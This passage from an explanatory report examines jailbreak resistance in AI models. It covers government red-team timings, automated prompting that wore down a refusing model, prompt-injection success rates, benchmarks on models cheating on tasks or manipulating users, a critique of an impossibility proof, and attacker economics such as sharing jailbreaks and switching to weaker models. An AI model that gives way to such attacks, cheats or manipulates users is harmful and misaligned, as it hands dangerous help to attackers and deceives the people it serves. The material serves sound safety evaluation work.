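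The time needed to jailbreak models has nevertheless increased. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a rise from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Davies reported a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the improvement applies only to the best-protected models and certain kinds of request. In one comparison, jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, while those for other harmful content took 10 minutes.

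If each time comes from a single search, luck could account for some of the 40-fold rise. If a search has a constant chance of success at every moment, two equally secure models would produce a gap of 42 times or more in this direction about once in 43 comparisons. Some real improvement is therefore likely, but the true factor could be much smaller than 40. The testers also learn as defences improve, so an attack lasting the same number of hours may be stronger in 2026 than in 2025.

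Davies attributed the gains to developers' investment in safeguards. Models' general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks, so developers can't expect a more capable model to resist them better without extra work.

In more recent testing, the team still got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express. The model was probably GPT-5.5, on which FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks using fixed attacks. During the reporter's visit, the team used its own algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a model that had at first refused, and the model eventually complied.

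### Gray Swan's tracker and sustained pressure

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker combines 17 benchmarks, most of which test how models behave as agents, such as whether they cheat on tasks or manipulate users. According to iAfrica, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, the tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article doesn't give a success rate or number of attempts, so this result is hard to compare with the other tests.

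The tracker's results for prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, show why the number of attempts matters. Gray Swan measured how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeded. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.16% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron. The chance that at least one of 1,000 attacks on Gemini succeeded would then be 79%, though the real figure could be lower because some tasks may be much harder to attack than others.

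Resisting one kind of attack also doesn't guarantee resisting another. Google's models were the best at resisting prompt injection in this test, but the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had 249 universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

### Vassilev's proof

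*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) offers a mathematical proof that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them and produce the forbidden information. Vassilev is a scientist at NIST, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the peer-reviewed version in May 2026.

The main version of the proof has three premises. The system accepts prompts of any length. Its policy forbids infinitely many of them, since anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. And the guardrails work as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the program can verify.

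Vassilev then adapts a 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It concerns the shortest program that can output a given text. A short program can print a million zeros, but a million random digits usually need a program about as long as the digits themselves. Take the statement "every program that outputs prompt $x$ is longer than $n$ bits". The argument has four steps:

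1. Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Imagine a search program that goes through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. The search program can be short, because writing down $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits. If $n$ is a million and the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits (an invented figure), the total is about 10,020.
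4. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,020 bits would output a prompt that supposedly needs more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

The argument shows that no such checker can prove every truth about prompts. But Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. The unprovable truths are about the length of the shortest program that could print a prompt, and a filter doesn't need that length to block the prompt. The proof also takes its prompts from the set that the policy already blocks.

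A filter that refuses every prompt is also a counterexample, since it has one rule and lets nothing through. The conclusion needs the further premise that the system must remain useful for a wide range of requests. With that premise it is very plausible, because people can disguise a request in so many ways. Vassilev makes this point informally, and the institute's success against every model it tested supports it better than the theorem does.

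He gives a second version for real models, which limit the length of a prompt. A filter for such a model could in principle store the right answer for every possible prompt, but nobody could compile the list, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of just 20 tokens.

Even if the conclusion is right, it establishes only that a successful prompt exists, not how long someone would need to find it. NIST notes that it provides no recipe for attackers. The answer to that prompt might also be too vague or inaccurate to help anyone. The theorem would hold both for a filter with one obscure gap and for a filter with thousands of obvious ones, so it can't help a developer choose between them.

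### The attacker's cost as a measure

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is that "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This is a better target than perfect security, because a developer can measure progress towards it. Similarly, in the spam game, a disguise is worth using only if it costs less than a delivered message earns.

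The difficulty is that the cost of finding a jailbreak isn't necessarily what each attacker pays. Attackers can share a method, and they can choose the easiest model that is capable enough for their purpose. If $C_i$ is the cost of finding a jailbreak for model $i$ and $N$ attackers share one, the cost to each is

$$\text{cost per attacker}=\frac{\min_i C_i}{N}$$

If a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model costs $14,200 to find and 245 people split the cost, each pays about $58, the same as the average cost of finding one alone on Grok 4.5. If someone posts the method for free, everyone else pays nearly nothing. But sharing also makes the developer more likely to notice the method and repair the filter. A $14,200 jailbreak costs $142 a day if it works for 100 days, but $7,100 a day if it works for two. A developer should therefore report how long jailbreaks stay usable as well as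 what they cost to find.

An attacker who can switch providers doesn't need a jailbreak that works on more than one provider's models. If Grok 4.5 can do the job, raising the cost of jailbreaking Claude from $14,200 to $1 million leaves the attacker's minimum cost at $58. NIST adds that a flaw found in one company's system is soon exploited in others with the same weakness, so the attacker's first choice of model may not matter much. But the minimum should include only models that can do the job. FAR.AI measured whether answers were relevant and detailed, not whether they were accurate or useful to an attacker, so $58 may buy a less useful answer than a jailbreak of a more capable model would.

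As with account monitoring, raising the cost of a jailbreak does the most good when no other model can do the same job. But a sum that would discourage a teenager is trivial for a state-backed group like GTG-1002, which may care more about losing its accounts halfway through an operation.
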